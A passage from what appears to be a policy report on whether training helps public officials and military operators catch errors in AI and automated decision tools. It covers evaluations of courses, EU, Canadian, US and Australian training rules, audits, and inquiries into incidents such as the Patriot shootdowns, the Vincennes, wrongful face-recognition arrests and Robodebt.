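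These officers evidently trusted a tool less when they learned of its limitations, which is encouraging for anyone who has to describe such limitations in an assessment. But the scenarios presented the precision and the death toll as facts. A real commander has to decide before she knows how many people will die, and has to find out whether the claimed precision applies to her operation. The officers never had to find an error, so the survey does not show how well they would judge an AI's advice.

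International regulation raised trust by about 0.09 compared with no regulation, even though the scenarios varied regulation independently of precision and casualties. The officers may reasonably have assumed that regulation has benefits the scenarios did not mention. Still, accreditation could similarly raise officials' trust in a system without making it more accurate.

The article is about strategic decisions, but its scenarios describe a technology used for purposes such as strikes and intelligence gathering, not a system that advises leaders on whether to go to war. Lushenko argues that attitudes probably carry over from one kind of use to the other, and suggests that researchers who disagree test explicitly strategic scenarios.

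The sample was also small. The Modern War Institute's *Trust but Verify*, Lushenko's earlier account of the survey, reports nearly 100 usable responses and says that they do not represent the US military. A month later, Lushenko gave the survey to nearly 500 cadets in university officer training. The cadets trusted the technology more than the senior officers did and were more willing to accept less accurate systems. The difference could come from age, experience or education, so it does not show that any course makes officers more cautious.

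### Courses for senior civil servants

Evaluators in Britain have run a randomised trial of the Digital Excellence Programme, an online course aimed mainly at the country's roughly 7,000 senior civil servants. Barnard, Zaidi and colleagues (2025) set out the plan for the trial in *LMEP-funded Digital Excellence Programme Pilot Evaluation*. One of the course's four modules, "Building AI Confidence in Government", takes about four hours and comes with a one-hour masterclass.

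The Cabinet Office's *Summary Report of the Digital Excellence Programme Pilot Randomised Control Trial* gives results for 47 people in the training group and 68 who were waiting to take the course. On the AI part of a questionnaire about attitudes, behaviour and intentions, the training group averaged 51.6 and the waiting group 48.2. The training group also scored higher overall, but the two groups reported similar productivity.

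The participants rated themselves, so the higher AI score could reflect better understanding or just greater confidence. The evaluators had written the questionnaire for this trial, and no other study had validated it. Another 43 people signed up but did not complete the final survey. If the trial had assigned equal numbers to each group, about 32 of them would have come from the training group and 11 from the waiting group. Those who stayed in the course may have been unusually keen, which would make the course look more effective than it was.

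Few of the participants are likely to have been top officials. All but one were recruited through emails to people who had recently finished the Fast Stream, a scheme for future leaders, or who belonged to accelerated schemes for staff just below the senior civil service or in its lowest grade. Busier and more senior people may be harder to teach. According to Barnard and colleagues, 1,081 people had enrolled on the course by August 2024, but only 470 had started it and 240 had finished. Some interviewees blamed heavy workloads.

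About three-quarters of participants told the evaluators that the course gave them new information, and 60% found it relevant to their role. Participants also wanted more practical applications and a newer AI module, since the existing one dated from 2023. The Cabinet Office report contains no test of whether participants could recognise a bad tool or a faulty assessment.

Accounts of other programmes provide even less evidence about judgement:

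- The Government Project Delivery Profession reports that 250 senior leaders of major projects have attended masterclasses and workshops on digital technology, data and AI.
- Imperial Policy Forum's *From Theory to Practice* describes a nine-month fellowship in which 20 senior civil servants worked on projects such as pilot AI tools for the criminal justice system.
- Apolitical's *Government AI Campus in Action* (2025), a report by the company that delivers the Digital Excellence Programme, draws on polls, surveys and a six-minute self-assessment of readiness for AI.

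These figures and projects show that officials took part and what they thought or worked on, but they don't show whether those officials now make better decisions about AI.

People involved in the Digital Excellence Programme told Barnard and colleagues that they wanted senior civil servants to be able to "ask the right questions" about their departments' plans. The programme's next trial could test this by giving participants a proposal for a fraud model that is "97% accurate", with no figure for how often its flags are right, and asking whether they would approve it. Evaluators could then count how many people in each group asked for the missing figure. They should also include a sound proposal to identify officials who object to everything.

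## Training rules and what audits find

Governments can also make training compulsory, which reaches officials who would not sign up for a voluntary course. Most of their rules require an organisation to provide training or assign trained people to a job, but hardly any require it to check whether those people can catch a tool's errors. Auditors have mostly looked at whether training exists and who has taken it.

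### The EU's duty to support AI literacy

Article 4 of the EU's AI Act covers every provider and deployer of an AI system, however low the risk. It took effect in February 2025. The EU's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the first set of amendments to the Act, replaced the article's original text on 27 July 2026. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up copy of the Act, shows both versions.

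| | Old Article 4 | New Article 4 |
|---|---|---|
| **Duty** | Take measures to ensure, as far as possible, that staff have enough AI literacy | Take measures to support the development of staff's AI literacy |
| **Level to reach** | "Sufficient", with no definition | No specific level that the organisation must guarantee for any individual |
| **People covered** | Staff and others who operate or use AI systems for the organisation | The same |
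| **What to take into account** | Their knowledge, experience, education and training, the context of use, and the people affected | The same |

The old version did not guarantee competence either, since it required organisations only to make their best efforts. The European Commission had already told employers in its 2025 *AI literacy questions and answers* that they had no duty to measure what their employees knew about AI.

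The bigger loss is the word "sufficient", which gave inspectors a standard to hold a department to. If every officer in a benefits department badly overestimated how often the tool's flags were right, the department could hardly have called their literacy sufficient. Now it can point to the course they took. It may still have to explain why it chose that course, because the measures must suit the context and the people affected, and a general video on chatbots is poorly suited to staff who refuse benefit claims. The national authorities that enforce the article will determine how much weight this argument carries.

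The amendment's preamble gives two reasons for the change: strict obligations did not suit every type of organisation, and they created extra work, particularly for smaller enterprises. Neither is a strong reason to relax the duty for a national benefits agency with thousands of caseworkers, but the new wording also applies to such an agency.

In return, the Commission must publish practical examples of how to comply, and the European Artificial Intelligence Board, which brings together the member states, must adopt recommendations that include common objectives. The Board could restore part of the lost standard by recommending, for example, that operators know how often their own tool is right. Following the Commission's examples will not be enough to show that an organisation complies. The Commission already keeps a public collection of training practices, and warns in *AI talent, skills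 and literacy* that copying them does not create a presumption of compliance.

The Act's definition of AI literacy, which covers informed deployment and awareness of AI's opportunities and risks, is also very general. An officer could meet it without knowing that her tool wrongly flags older claimants. In a 2026 policy brief, the think tank interface argues that the depth of a worker's knowledge should depend on her role and tasks, and that employers need a way to measure it. The think tank found no published evidence that any AI literacy programme, public or private, does what Article 4 requires, though some may do so.

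### Stricter duties for high-risk systems

The Act sets stricter rules for systems it classes as high-risk. Its list of high-risk uses includes many in policing, migration, and decisions on eligibility for public benefits. Two articles matter most for operators, and the Omnibus left the wording of both unchanged.

Under the European Commission's *Article 14*, taken from the consolidated text of the Act, a provider must design the system so that people can oversee it effectively. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the people who oversee it must be able to:

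- understand its capacities and limitations, and monitor it for anomalies and unexpected performance
- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret its output correctly
- decide not to use the output, or override or reverse it
- interrupt the system or stop it safely.

This list covers reasonably well four of the five steps to catching an error, but it omits the third, checking the output against evidence from outside the tool. An officer using a fraud model could have an excellent manual, a clear display and a prominent override button, and still have nothing to compare the flag with.

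The European Commission's *Article 26* requires deployers to assign oversight to people who have the necessary competence, training, authority and support. Because the article lists competence and training separately, a department cannot satisfy it with course certificates alone. "Support" could include manageable caseloads, although the article leaves deployers free to organise their own resources and sets no standard for how long an officer should have for each case.

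The article does not require a test of competence, but deployers must monitor how the system operates and keep its automatic logs for at least six months, where they control them. A department could combine the logs with rechecked cases to estimate how many of the tool's errors its staff catch. If it kept the logs for only six months, it would lose many of them before slow appeals revealed which outputs were wrong.

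Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, criticise how the Act divides responsibility for automation bias. The provider must make overseers aware of the bias, but its causes include the work setting, which the provider does not control. Laux and Ruschemeier also think an awareness requirement will be hard to enforce. An inspector can check whether the manual contains a warning, but a warning is weak evidence that an officer remains aware of the bias while processing claims.

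Awareness may also be the wrong target. In Vicente and Matute's third experiment, most people who used the AI noticed that it made errors but still did worse than people without it. Laux and Ruschemeier question whether the Act should regulate the risk of automation bias directly instead of only requiring awareness. A direct rule might, for example, limit the share of deliberately planted errors that staff could miss, though someone would have to choose those errors carefully.

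### Two people for a biometric match

Article 14 has a stricter rule for systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other biometric data. The deployer may not act on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately confirmed it.

Suppose two people check each face match, and each would wrongly accept 20% of false matches. Both would accept 4% if their mistakes were independent, and 20%, the same as with one checker, if they always made the same mistakes. The real figure is presumably in between, because they are comparing the same two pictures and a face that fools one of them will often fool the other. A department could push it towards 4% by hiding the first person's answer from the second, and by giving one of them other evidence, such as where the suspect was that day.

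The rule does not apply to law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum if EU or national law treats it as disproportionate. Those services are the most likely to use such systems, so national legislatures will decide how much protection remains.

### Why most of these duties have not started

The duties for the listed high-risk uses were due to start on 2 August 2026. Less than a week before that date, the European Union postponed them to 2 December 2027. For systems that are high-risk because they are regulated products or safety components of them, the duties start on 2 August 2028. According to the preamble, the technical standards that providers need were late, and so were the national bodies that would supervise providers and assess their systems.

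A high-risk system already in service when the duties begin is exempt until someone significantly changes its design. For systems intended for public authorities, the exemption ends on 2 August 2030 at the latest.

A department that puts a high-risk system for assessing benefit claims into service in November 2027, and never redesigns it, has until August 2030 to assign oversight to competent, trained people. A department that puts the same system into service in January 2028 must do so from the first day. This gives a department that is short of trainers an incentive to install its tool early, although a careful senior official should do the opposite.

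Until then, Article 4 is the Act's main rule on training for these operators, though data protection and national law may also require training. Because the other two articles were delayed, the weakening of Article 4 matters more.

One change in the Omnibus could improve the content of training. A department that turns a general chatbot into a high-risk tool may become the provider of that tool. The original provider must then cooperate and tell the department about known limitations and failure modes, which is the information a trainer needs most. This duty does not apply if the original provider has clearly specified that customers must not turn its system into a high-risk one, and many suppliers will probably add that restriction to their terms.

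The EDPS's *Self-assessment checklist* (2026) gives EU institutions more detailed advice. It includes mandatory training for new users on a system's capabilities and limits, with possible failure scenarios, as well as exercises based on known failures and lessons learned, and training on automation bias. The exercises come closer to the practice an operator needs than anything in Articles 4, 14 or 26. However, institutions assess themselves, and one that had run a single exercise with two obvious errors could mark the item as done.

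### Canada's training duties by level of impact

Canada regulates its own departments through the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making*. The Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* confirms that the directive applies to tools that assist an official as well as those that replace one. Before a system goes into production, the department completes an impact assessment that assigns the system to one of four levels. In the 2023 version of the directive, the training requirements rise with the level.

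| Level | Likely effect of the decisions | Required training |
|---|---|---|
| **I** | Little or none, reversible and brief | None |
| **II** | Moderate, probably reversible and short-term | Documentation on the system's design and functionality |
| **III** | High, difficult to reverse and ongoing | The same documentation, and completed training courses |
| **IV** | Very high, irreversible and perpetual | The same documentation, recurring courses, and a means of verifying that staff have completed them |

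The directive defines the purpose of this training well, requiring employees to learn enough about the system's design, function and implementation to review, explain and oversee it. But even at Level IV, the department only has to verify that employees completed the course, so an officer who took it every year but could not identify a wrong output would still count as trained.

The scale makes sense for fully automated systems, which may make Level I and II decisions without direct human involvement and so may have no operator to train. It works less well for a tool that advises an official on a Level II decision, because the official might receive only a document. A delayed benefit payment could plausibly be Level II, since the department can pay the money later, but a claimant who misses her rent in the meantime may find the effect harder to reverse.

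Canada also requires the head of the department to approve a Level III system, and the Treasury Board, a committee of ministers, to approve a Level IV system. At Levels II to IV, the department must either have outside experts review the system or publish its specifications in a peer-reviewed journal. The training requirement covers employees who oversee the system, but it doesn't specify what the people who approve it should know. The outside review could make up for this if ministers read it.

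The Government of Canada proposed revisions in *Text changes to the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (November 2024), so departments should check the training table in the latest version of the directive before relying on these levels.

### The United States, Australia and the armed forces

In the United States, an April 2025 memorandum from the Office of Management and Budget, *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust*, sets rules for federal agencies' use of "high-impact" AI. This is AI whose output is a principal basis for decisions with significant effects on people's rights or safety. Agencies must ensure that its operators have enough training, assessment and oversight to interpret its output and act on it. The training should be periodic and specific to the tool. Agencies had a year to adopt this and the other minimum practices, and an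 agency's chief AI officer can waive them in particular cases.

OMB's training rule is better than Article 4 because it connects the training to a particular tool and mentions assessment. But OMB does not set a test or a pass mark. One agency could assess operators by planting errors in realistic cases, while another could give them a quiz at the end of a video.

A separate American law, passed in 2022, requires AI training for federal staff who buy and manage technology. Training them is sensible because they make some of the senior decision-maker's choices. The law also calls for measuring participation and collecting feedback, but neither would show whether staff had become better at rejecting a bad tool.

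The first version of Australia's *Policy for the responsible use of AI in government*, which took effect in September 2024, strongly recommended that agencies teach all staff the fundamentals of AI, with further training for some roles. A new version with more mandatory requirements took effect in December 2025. Agencies that train everybody don't have to predict who will use AI, which is difficult now that any official can open a chatbot. But a course for everybody can't cover any one tool in much detail.

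The EU's AI Act does not apply to systems that states use exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. The *Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy*, which the United States launched in 2023, covers military systems but is not legally binding. States that endorse it accept that personnel who use military AI, or approve its use, should be trained to understand the system's capabilities and limitations well enough to make judgements in context and reduce the risk of automation bias.

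The declaration is unusual in explicitly including the people who approve a system's use in its training commitment. A general who decides that a targeting tool is fit for a campaign needs to know where it fails at least as much as the analyst who uses it does. But endorsing states do not have to publish what their courses contain, so outsiders will find it hard to tell whether a state has kept its promise.

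| Rule | Who | On what | Must anyone test competence? |
|---|---|---|---|
| **EU, Article 4 (since July 2026)** | Staff and others who operate or use AI for the organisation | General AI literacy, suited to their background and the context | No |
| **EU, Articles 14 and 26 (mostly from December 2027)** | People who oversee high-risk systems | Limitations, automation bias, interpretation and override | Competence is necessary, but no test is specified |
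| **EDPS checklist** | Users of decision-support systems in EU institutions | Limits, known failures, automation bias and ethics | Includes exercises. Institutions assess themselves |
| **Canada, Level II (2023 text)** | Employees who oversee the system | Documentation on design and functionality | No |
| **Canada, Level III (2023 text)** | The same | The same, with courses | No, only completion |
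| **Canada, Level IV (2023 text)** | The same | The same, with recurring courses | No, but the department must be able to verify completion |
| **United States, OMB (2025)** | Operators of high-impact AI | The particular tool, its output and its risks | "Assessment" is necessary, in a form that the agency chooses |
| **Australia (2024 version)** | All staff, with more for some roles | Fundamentals of AI | No |
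| **Political Declaration (2023)** | Personnel who use or approve military AI | Capabilities, limitations and automation bias | No |

### American agents and face recognition

The best-known audit of training for an AI decision tool is *Facial Recognition Services* (2023), by the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress. It covered seven law enforcement agencies in the Departments of Homeland Security and Justice. Their staff sent photographs of unknown people to outside services, which returned possible matches.

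All seven agencies started using the services without requiring training in face recognition. They ran about 60,000 searches with no such requirement in place. By April 2023, two of the seven had introduced one.

FBI officials had told colleagues that certain staff had to take training before using one of the services, but in practice the bureau only recommended it. GAO found that 10 of the 196 FBI staff who had accessed the service, about 5%, had completed the training. An official who understood AI well could still have approved the service in the mistaken belief that its users were trained.

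The auditors made ten recommendations on training and on policies to protect civil rights, and both departments agreed with them. Homeland Security issued a department-wide directive on face recognition in the same month as the report, and the Justice Department adopted an interim policy in December 2023. Such policies can supply the training requirement that GAO found missing. Checking whether everyone with access has completed the training would require comparing the list of users with the list of people who finished the course, as GAO did for the FBI.

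### British shortages of specialists

British auditors have looked instead at the skills public bodies need to adopt AI. For *Use of artificial intelligence in government* (2024), the National Audit Office surveyed public bodies in autumn 2023. Of the 87 that replied, 37% had already deployed AI, and about 70% described skills as a barrier to adopting it. In a March 2025 report with almost the same title, the House of Commons Public Accounts Committee added that about half of the digital and data posts the civil service advertised in 2024 had gone unfilled.

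These figures mainly cover specialists who can buy, build and run AI systems. They do not show how many caseworkers understand the tools they use. A department could hire all the data scientists it wanted without its benefits officers understanding those tools.

The two shortages are connected, however, because measuring a tool's errors takes specialists. A department with too few of them may not know what share of the tool's flags are correct, or whether an update has changed that share. Its operator training might then cover automation bias well but include no facts about the tool the operators use.

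### Staff who use generative AI

Audits of generative AI are more recent, and its use has grown rapidly. GAO reported in July 2025 that the number of generative AI uses listed by 11 federal agencies rose from 32 in 2023 to 282 in 2024. These figures count uses, not users, and agencies may have become better at listing them. Even so, a course designed in 2023 will have missed most of the ways agency staff now use these tools.

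In January 2026, the inspector general of the US Department of Veterans Affairs warned that the department's health service had no formal mechanism for identifying, tracking and resolving the risks of chat tools that clinicians could use for patient care. This is strictly a monitoring failure, but trainers cannot teach with the tools' real mistakes if nobody collects them.

Surveys of workers are broader but less detailed. For *Trust, attitudes and use of artificial intelligence* (2025), Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues surveyed more than 48,000 people in 47 countries. About two in five said they had received some training or education in AI. Among employees who used AI at work, 66% said they had relied on its output without evaluating its accuracy, and 56% said they had made mistakes because of AI.

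The 66% is less alarming than it sounds because it includes anyone who had ever accepted AI output without checking it. It combines sensible cases, such as accepting a chatbot's suggested title for a meeting, with unwise ones, such as accepting its summary of an asylum interview. The respondents also came from every kind of employer. A more useful approach would be to ask officials how many of the last ten outputs that affected a member of the public they had checked, and compare their answers with logs, since people may not remember or admit what they did.

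### Three gaps

Auditors use "lack of training" for at least three different situations, and each has a different remedy.

**Some deployments have no training requirement.** The seven American agencies initially had none. DWP deliberately requires no training on its advances model because it hides the model from staff. The remedy is to require training or to have a good reason for not requiring it.

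**A rule requires the training, but staff have not taken it.** A department can find this gap in its own records and close it by denying officers access to the tool until they finish the course. The FBI's case falls between this gap and the previous one because its officials described the training as compulsory, but nothing compelled anyone to take it. An auditor could therefore have recorded either a failure of compliance, based on what officials had said, or a missing rule, based on how the service worked in practice.

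**Staff have taken the training, but nobody has tested what they can do.** Every rule in the table permits this, except possibly OMB's. This gap is the hardest to see because the department's records look perfect. Allegheny County's call screeners had taken basic training but knew little about their tool, and their training records would not have shown the problem.

A hypothetical department shows how the three can combine. It gives all 1,000 of its operators a test with seeded errors. Of those who have taken its course, 70% pass, compared with 60% of those who have not.

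| | Operators | Pass the test | Fail the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| **No rule requires them to train** | 200 | 120 | 80 |
| **A rule requires it, but they have not done it** | 200 | 120 | 80 |
| **They have taken the course** | 600 | 420 | 180 |
| **Total** | 1,000 | 660 | 340 |

The department could truthfully report that 75% of the staff required to take the course have done so. An auditor would probably tell it to train the rest, even though more than half of the people who fail the test (180 of 340) have already taken the course.

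Suppose the course accounts for the whole ten-point difference. If the department trained the remaining 400 operators, another 40 would pass. If it instead improved the course so that 80% of those who had taken it passed, another 60 would. Without the test, the department could not tell that the second option was better, and only the first would raise its coverage figure.

A department that closes the first two gaps before looking at the third may spend a lot of money giving everyone a course that does not work. Testing a few dozen trained and untrained staff first would be cheaper.

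### Why coverage figures do not establish harm

GAO's figures on the 60,000 searches show that agencies took a risk, and their leaders can fairly be criticized for it. The figures don't measure how many searches went wrong or how many of those errors training would have prevented.

GAO's count of 60,000 searches does not show how many false leads the missing training requirement caused. If untrained staff pursued a wrong candidate in 1% of those searches, they would produce 600 false leads. The missing requirement would be responsible for 300 of them if training halved the error rate, and for none if training had no effect. The count is also consistent with training that made staff less accurate.

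Even without a training requirement, some agents may have learned to compare faces in an earlier job or taken a course by choice. The 10 FBI staff who completed the training may have forgotten it.

The share of staff trained can also mislead if some staff use a tool much more than others. The 10 trained FBI staff made up 5% of the bureau's users of the service, but they could have run half of the bureau's searches or none of them. An auditor should therefore report both the share of staff with a certificate and the share of searches or decisions made by trained staff.

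The outcome also depends on what investigators do after the operator's decision. They can discard a false face match before it harms anyone if they treat it only as a lead, but some police have treated matches as proof and arrested the wrong person. A training record cannot show whether training the operator would have prevented those arrests, or whether the investigator needed the training instead.

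None of this makes high coverage reassuring. It was 100% among the physicians in the Pakistani trial, and planted errors still lowered their scores.

To connect training with harm, an auditor could ask experienced staff to review a random sample of decisions blind, as the field studies propose, and compare how often trained and untrained operators made errors by following the tool. The comparison is fair only if the two groups handle similar cases, but departments often give the hardest cases to their best-trained staff.

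An agency that is about to make a course compulsory can avoid this problem by training its offices in random order and doing the audit before the last offices start. Once everyone has taken the course, there will be no untrained staff to compare with the trained ones.

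## Incidents and official inquiries

An audit can count the staff who took a course. An inquiry into a failure reconstructs particular decisions, sometimes second by second, so it can help show whether the people involved lacked knowledge or something else. Four questions apply to each case:

1. Which limitation of the system mattered?
2. Who knew about it beforehand?
3. What had the operators learned?
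4. Could training have prevented the harm?

Several of these systems did not use AI. The two military systems, Patriot and Aegis, followed programmed rules; Britain's Horizon was accounting software; and Australia's Robodebt relied on simple arithmetic. They are still relevant because in each case people had to decide whether to believe a computer's output, and a mistake could ruin or end someone's life.

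### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

Early in the invasion of Iraq, an American Patriot missile battery shot down a British Tornado jet that was returning to its base in Kuwait, killing both crew members. Patriot's computer, which classifies objects detected by its radar, had classified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile (a weapon that homes in on radar) heading straight for the battery. The Patriot crew sent an identification request, got no reply and fired.

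The UK Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004) summarises the findings of a Royal Air Force board of inquiry. The Patriot system's criteria for identifying anti-radiation missiles were very broad because they covered missiles from all over the world, and a Tornado descending towards its base met them. The board thought the criteria should have reflected the weapons Iraq was known to have.

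The identity check also failed. The Tornado's transponder should have answered the signal, but it had a fault that the crew did not know about. The battery could also have requested a second, unencrypted code that all coalition aircraft used, but it had not loaded the codes. The battery's communications equipment had not yet arrived from the United States, so it relied on a radio relay through a neighbouring battery and had a poor picture of the friendly aircraft around it.

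Some of this was known before the war. The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the US defence secretary, found that the encrypted identification system had performed poorly in many training exercises, and its task force was puzzled that nobody had fixed it.

The Ministry of Defence describes the Patriot crew as "fully trained". Their instructors had taught them to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. They had practised recognising generic threats, but not false alarms or the specific threats from Iraq. They had about one minute to decide. If they had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed.

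Practice with false alarms might therefore have saved the aircraft, though the crew would also have needed permission to delay firing and would still have had little to check the classification against. The doctrine of firing early made sense for the heavy missile attacks that Patriot's designers had in mind. In Iraq, according to the Defense Science Board, coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties while Patriot engaged nine ballistic missiles. If the system had mistaken one sortie in 4,600 for a ballistic missile, about half of its missile alarms would have been false. Crews needed to know how likely an alarm was to be false, just as a benefits officer needs to know how often a fraud flag is right. The board recommended giving operators more control, which would require new software and displays as well as new training.

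On 2 April 2003, Patriot missiles killed Nathan White, a US Navy pilot. Riggs (2004), a television reporter who had been embedded with a Patriot battery, found that friendly aircraft had appeared on Patriot radars as incoming missiles. Similar problems had surfaced in a unit in Jordan months earlier, but nobody had alerted the operators or the aircrews. If so, instructors could not have taught operators about this limitation unless the people who knew of it had reported it.

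The official explanations emphasized different causes. *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004) reported that US Central Command, which ran the war, attributed the misidentification of the Tornado to the aircraft's transponder and said that the Patriot crew had followed procedures and rules of engagement. The British board listed the transponder as one of eight contributory factors, alongside training, firing doctrine and the planning of aircraft routes. *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (Ricks, 2004) reported that a military investigation traced the Navy jet's shootdown to operators at two Patriot batteries. White's father, a former combat pilot, said he did not hold the operators personally responsible.

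### Whether the Vincennes crew rejected correct information

The Patriot crews trusted a computer that was wrong. *What is Human in Judgment?* presents the USS Vincennes as an example of the opposite problem, algorithm aversion. The paper says that the ship's Aegis combat system correctly identified an Iranian airliner as civilian and that the crew rejected this output. The official investigation supports only part of that account.

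The American cruiser Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655 near the Strait of Hormuz on 3 July 1988, killing all 290 people on board. The ship's Aegis system combined radar, computers and displays to track many objects at once. In the US Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988), the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff notes that nobody had ever advertised Aegis as able to identify the type of aircraft it was tracking. Human operators had to do that. One operator labelled the flight "unknown, assumed enemy", and another later tagged it as an F-14, a fighter that Iran flew. Aegis never identified the aircraft as an airliner, so the crew did not reject a correct identification from the system.

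Aegis did, however, hold correct data about the flight, which investigators recovered from the ship's tapes.

| | Data in the system | What crew members reported or recalled |
|---|---|---|
| **Identification code** | Only Mode III, which civilian aircraft use | Also Mode II, with a code linked to Iranian F-14s |
| **Altitude shortly before firing** | Over 12,000 feet and climbing | About 7,800 feet and descending |
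| **Speed at that point** | About 380 knots | About 445 knots |
| **Type of aircraft** | None, apart from the label that the crew entered | F-14 |

The F-14 label probably came from a limitation of the identification equipment. An operator read an aircraft's code by placing a "gate" over the aircraft, which limited the replies he saw to that area. The gate did not move with the aircraft. The identification supervisor selected the airliner as it left Bandar Abbas, an airport that Iran's air force also used, and kept it selected for almost 90 seconds. His gate stayed near the airport, so he may well have picked up a military aircraft on the ground and attributed its code to the airliner.

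Training could have prevented this mistake. An operator who knew that the gate did not follow the selected aircraft would have moved it and asked for the code again. The investigators recommended reviewing how the Navy trained these operators and changing the gate to follow the selected aircraft, so that operators would not have to remember to move it.

The false reports of a descent are harder to explain. The officer who made most of them had the correct altitude on his own display. He may have confused altitude with range. A medical team suggested "scenario fulfilment", in which people unconsciously distort new information to fit what they are convinced is happening. The captain's main adviser on air defence passed the reports on without checking his own display, because he trusted the people who made them. The captain relied on his operators to read such displays, and the large screens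 he watched could not show altitude.

The investigators concluded that the captain might not have fired if he had relied only on the system's data. *What is Human in Judgment?* is therefore right that better use of Aegis could have saved the airliner. But the term "algorithm aversion" poorly describes officers who believed their colleagues were reading them the computer's data.

The ship's preparation had gaps. It left for the Gulf on five days' notice and missed two exercises designed for the region, though the crew did other training on the way, including an exercise in distinguishing attacking aircraft from normal air traffic. The commanders in the Gulf first sent ships a schedule of airline flights on 28 June, five days before the shootdown. The identification supervisor checked the schedule when Flight 655 appeared, but the flight had left 27 minutes late.

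The investigators judged the ship's crew adequately trained, except for one officer who had not completed the qualification for his air-defence post. But they also recommended exercises in which some target drones fly like airliners. A crew can evidently meet every existing training standard and still lack practice in telling airliners from attacking aircraft.

Senior officers disagreed about whether more accurate reports would have changed the outcome. The chairman of the Joint Chiefs thought they probably would not have. Even without the F-14 label, the aircraft would have been an unidentified contact approaching the ship and ignoring its warnings. General Crist, the head of Central Command, thought the last report of a rapid descent might have been pivotal. If the chairman was right, the captain would probably have fired even if perfectly trained operators had given him accurate information.

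The captain had less than four minutes between learning of the possible threat and deciding to fire. He was also fighting Iranian gunboats, with one of his two guns jammed and the ship turning so sharply that books and equipment fell to the floor. When an officer called out that the aircraft might be commercial, he raised his hand to acknowledge the warning. On the USS Sides, about 18 miles away, the captain decided the same aircraft was not a threat, and members of his crew recognised it as a regular airline flight. But the Sides was not in a gun battle, and the aircraft was not flying towards it.

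Telling operators to trust computers less might have helped the Patriot crew, but it would have been bad advice on the Vincennes. Both crews needed to check an aircraft's label against other evidence. The Vincennes crew had that evidence on a small display, while the Patriot crew mostly lacked it.

### Arrests after face-recognition matches

In January 2020, Detroit police arrested Robert Williams in front of his wife and daughters and held him for about 30 hours on suspicion of stealing watches from a shop in 2018. Face-recognition software had wrongly matched a blurry still from the shop's security video to his old driving licence photograph.

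The software had returned a lookalike, its usual kind of error. The police received the match with a written warning that it was only an investigative lead and not grounds for an arrest. The detective then showed a photo line-up that included Williams to a security contractor who had seen the theft only on video. She picked him out, and the police used her identification to get a warrant.

The line-up repeated the software's comparison, so it did not provide independent evidence. The software had selected Williams because he resembled the man in the video, and the contractor then chose the photograph that most resembled the same man. Even a real eyewitness could make this mistake, since an innocent person picked by the software for resembling the thief will tend to stand out in a line-up.

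Training could have taught the detective this if it had gone beyond telling him that matches can be wrong. The settlement that Williams reached with the city in June 2024 includes training on the risks of face recognition and on its higher rate of misidentifying people of colour. It also bars Detroit police from arresting anyone solely because of a match or a line-up that directly follows one. Before they hold a line-up, they need independent and reliable evidence linking the suspect to the crime. The city also agreed to audit the cases since 2017 in which police had used face recognition to obtain an arrest warrant.

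The restriction on line-ups is probably the most valuable term, because it applies even when a detective has forgotten the course. It makes checking against independent evidence, the third of the five steps for catching an error, a requirement for going ahead rather than a skill.

Detroit police arrested Porcha Woodruff for a carjacking in February 2023, before the settlement. A witness had picked her photograph from a line-up after a face-recognition match. She was eight months pregnant, which should have been easy to check against the video of the suspect. The city's police chief blamed poor investigative work, not the software. His criticism had merit, but the software had contributed to the error by selecting someone who resembled the suspect.

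Wrongful arrests have continued elsewhere. In April 2025, New York police arrested Trevis Williams after a facial recognition match and a line-up, although he was about eight inches taller than the man the victim had described. In July 2025, police arrested Angela Lipps in Tennessee for bank fraud in Fargo, North Dakota. She spent more than five months in jail before her bank records showed she had been in Tennessee at the time. Detectives need no knowledge of AI to check a suspect's height, an obvious pregnancy or bank records, but nobody checked this evidence before the arrests.

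### A football match that never took place

In October 2025, a safety advisory group in Birmingham barred supporters of the Israeli football club Maccabi Tel Aviv from a match at Aston Villa. It acted on advice from West Midlands Police, who cited trouble at earlier matches. One of these, a game between Maccabi and the London club West Ham, had never taken place and came from a false output by Microsoft Copilot, a language model assistant.

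By then, it was widely known that language models produce plausible but false claims. Staff could have caught this error by checking a list of past fixtures, whatever the force had taught them about Copilot. The fictitious match still passed the force's own checks and reached the group that made the decision.

The chief constable then told MPs that the force did not use AI and that the error had come from an ordinary internet search. In January 2026, he corrected this and confirmed that the source was Copilot. He retired that month, after the home secretary said she had lost confidence in him. Even the chief constable had not known that his staff used the tool, so he could not have set rules for checking it.

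The chief inspector of constabulary's review, also in January 2026, found that the force had shown confirmation bias, looking for evidence to support a ban it already favoured. It had overstated the threat from Maccabi's supporters and understated the threat to them. The invented match was one of several inaccuracies, and the others arose without AI. Training officers on Copilot's errors might have kept the match out of the advice, but the force would probably still have recommended the ban.

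A senior officer asking for the original source of every factual claim before signing such advice would be a better safeguard. This would catch claims that a language model invented or that people exaggerated. It also takes less skill than detecting AI-generated text, which is often impossible.

### Warnings that leaders did not act on

In three of the best-known failures of public-sector computing, people noticed that something was wrong and said so, so better training in noticing errors would have made little difference.

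From 2015 to 2019, Australia's Department of Human Services ran Robodebt, a computer system for finding people who had supposedly been overpaid benefits. The Institute on Governance's *Towards a Considered Use of AI Technologies in Government* (2023) classifies it as automated decision-making with little human oversight. The system's central error was to spread a person's yearly income evenly across the year. If a woman earned A$1,000 a fortnight for half the year, then lost her job and claimed benefits for the other half, the system would treat her as having earned A$500 every fortnight, including while she was on benefits, and demand money back.

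Before Robodebt, officers checked suspected debts with employers. Under Robodebt, a person who received a debt letter had to prove that the debt was wrong, sometimes with payslips from years before. The government wrongly collected about A$750 million from some 381,000 people.

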